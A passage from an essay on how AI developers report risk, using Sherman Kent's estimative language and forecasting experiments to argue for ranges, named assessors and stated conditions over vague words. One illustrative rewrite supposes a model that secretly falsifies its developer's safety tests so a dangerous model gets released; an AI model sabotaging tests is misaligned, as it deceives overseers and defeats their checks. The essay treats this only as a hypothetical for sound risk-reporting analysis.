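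Numbers easily get separated from their conditions. Kent describes speculative tables about how a foreign country might divide its nuclear material among future weapons. His office printed a warning across them in red not to use them without the full text of the cautions. A developer could similarly put the conditions inside its charts, so that a screenshot includes them.

### Two sentences rewritten

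Suppose an invented company uses NVIDIA's formula for hazards and announces:

> Our safeguards have cut the risk of disinformation by a third, from 48 to 32 out of 64.

The claim treats an ordinal score as a ratio scale. A better version would be:

> Disinformation now scores 32 on our ordinal scale from 1 to 64, down from 48, because a new filter lowered our rating for its frequency from medium to low. We use the score to rank hazards for further work, and it doesn't show how much the risk has fallen. We give every hazard that scores above 24 a second review, and we chose that cutoff because our staff can't review more. We have no estimate of the probability of harm.

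The revised sentence still attributes the improvement to the filter, and it adds that disinformation scored above the cut-off and will get a second review.

The same company might write about its newest model:

> The risk from misalignment is low.

With an estimate from its assessors, it could write instead:

> We rate the risk from sabotage "low" (1 in 20,000 to 1 in 200), the second of five ordinal levels. The range is for the probability that, within twelve months, the model secretly falsifies our safety tests and we release a dangerous model that we would otherwise have withheld. It covers the separate judgements of five assessors, who assumed that we use the model only internally and keep our present monitoring. We have no record of outcomes to check it against. We raised the rating from "very low" because recent incidents made us less confident in that monitoring. If the rating reached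 "moderate", we would stop letting the model run tests without supervision, because we could no longer rely on the results.

The company's own assessors gave estimates from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 200, and reporting a range that spans a factor of 100 may embarrass the company. But a regulator who would accept the lower risk and not the higher one can now see that the assessors' disagreement matters to the decision.

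### The objection that numbers claim too much

One of Kent's colleagues accused him of trying to give language a "bogus precision". The same worry applies to AI risk models, whose exact totals can hide very rough assumptions. If a company publishes "1 in 20,000 to 1 in 200", readers may think it measured something when five people wrote down guesses. Kent also conceded that many readers don't notice careful distinctions, so a writer can be exact and still be misunderstood.

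Experiments on forecasters' credibility give this objection only partial support. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) confirmed earlier findings that when forecasters give a low probability to something that then happens, they are more credible if they used numbers. When the unlikely event didn't happen, however, forecasters who had used words were more credible. For high-probability forecasts, the format made no difference. Words may therefore win more trust than numbers when a developer calls a catastrophe unlikely and it never occurs.

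Their second experiment found that words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than they convey a probability, and that numbers do the reverse. Readers may therefore take "the risk is low" as advice to go ahead. That may suit a company that wants to release a model, but it isn't much use to someone who wants to decide independently whether the risk is acceptable.

The objection is strongest against a single exact figure and much weaker against a wide range reported with the names or number of the assessors and the evidence they used, because the width of the range shows how little they know. An undefined word isn't a more modest claim than a number. Assessors whose private estimates differ a thousandfold can all sign a report that calls the risk "low", and readers won't learn that they disagree.

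Some events may be too poorly understood to assign even a wide range of probabilities. Calling the probability "low" would also be wrong, because it implies that the probability is small. Kent's rule would be to call such an event possible without saying how likely it is. He knew this answer was hard to give, because officials who didn't get the estimate they wanted would ask what the analysts were paid for. A regulator who demands a number from every developer will probably get one, even from developers with nothing to base it on, so the rules should allow "we can't estimate this" as an answer.
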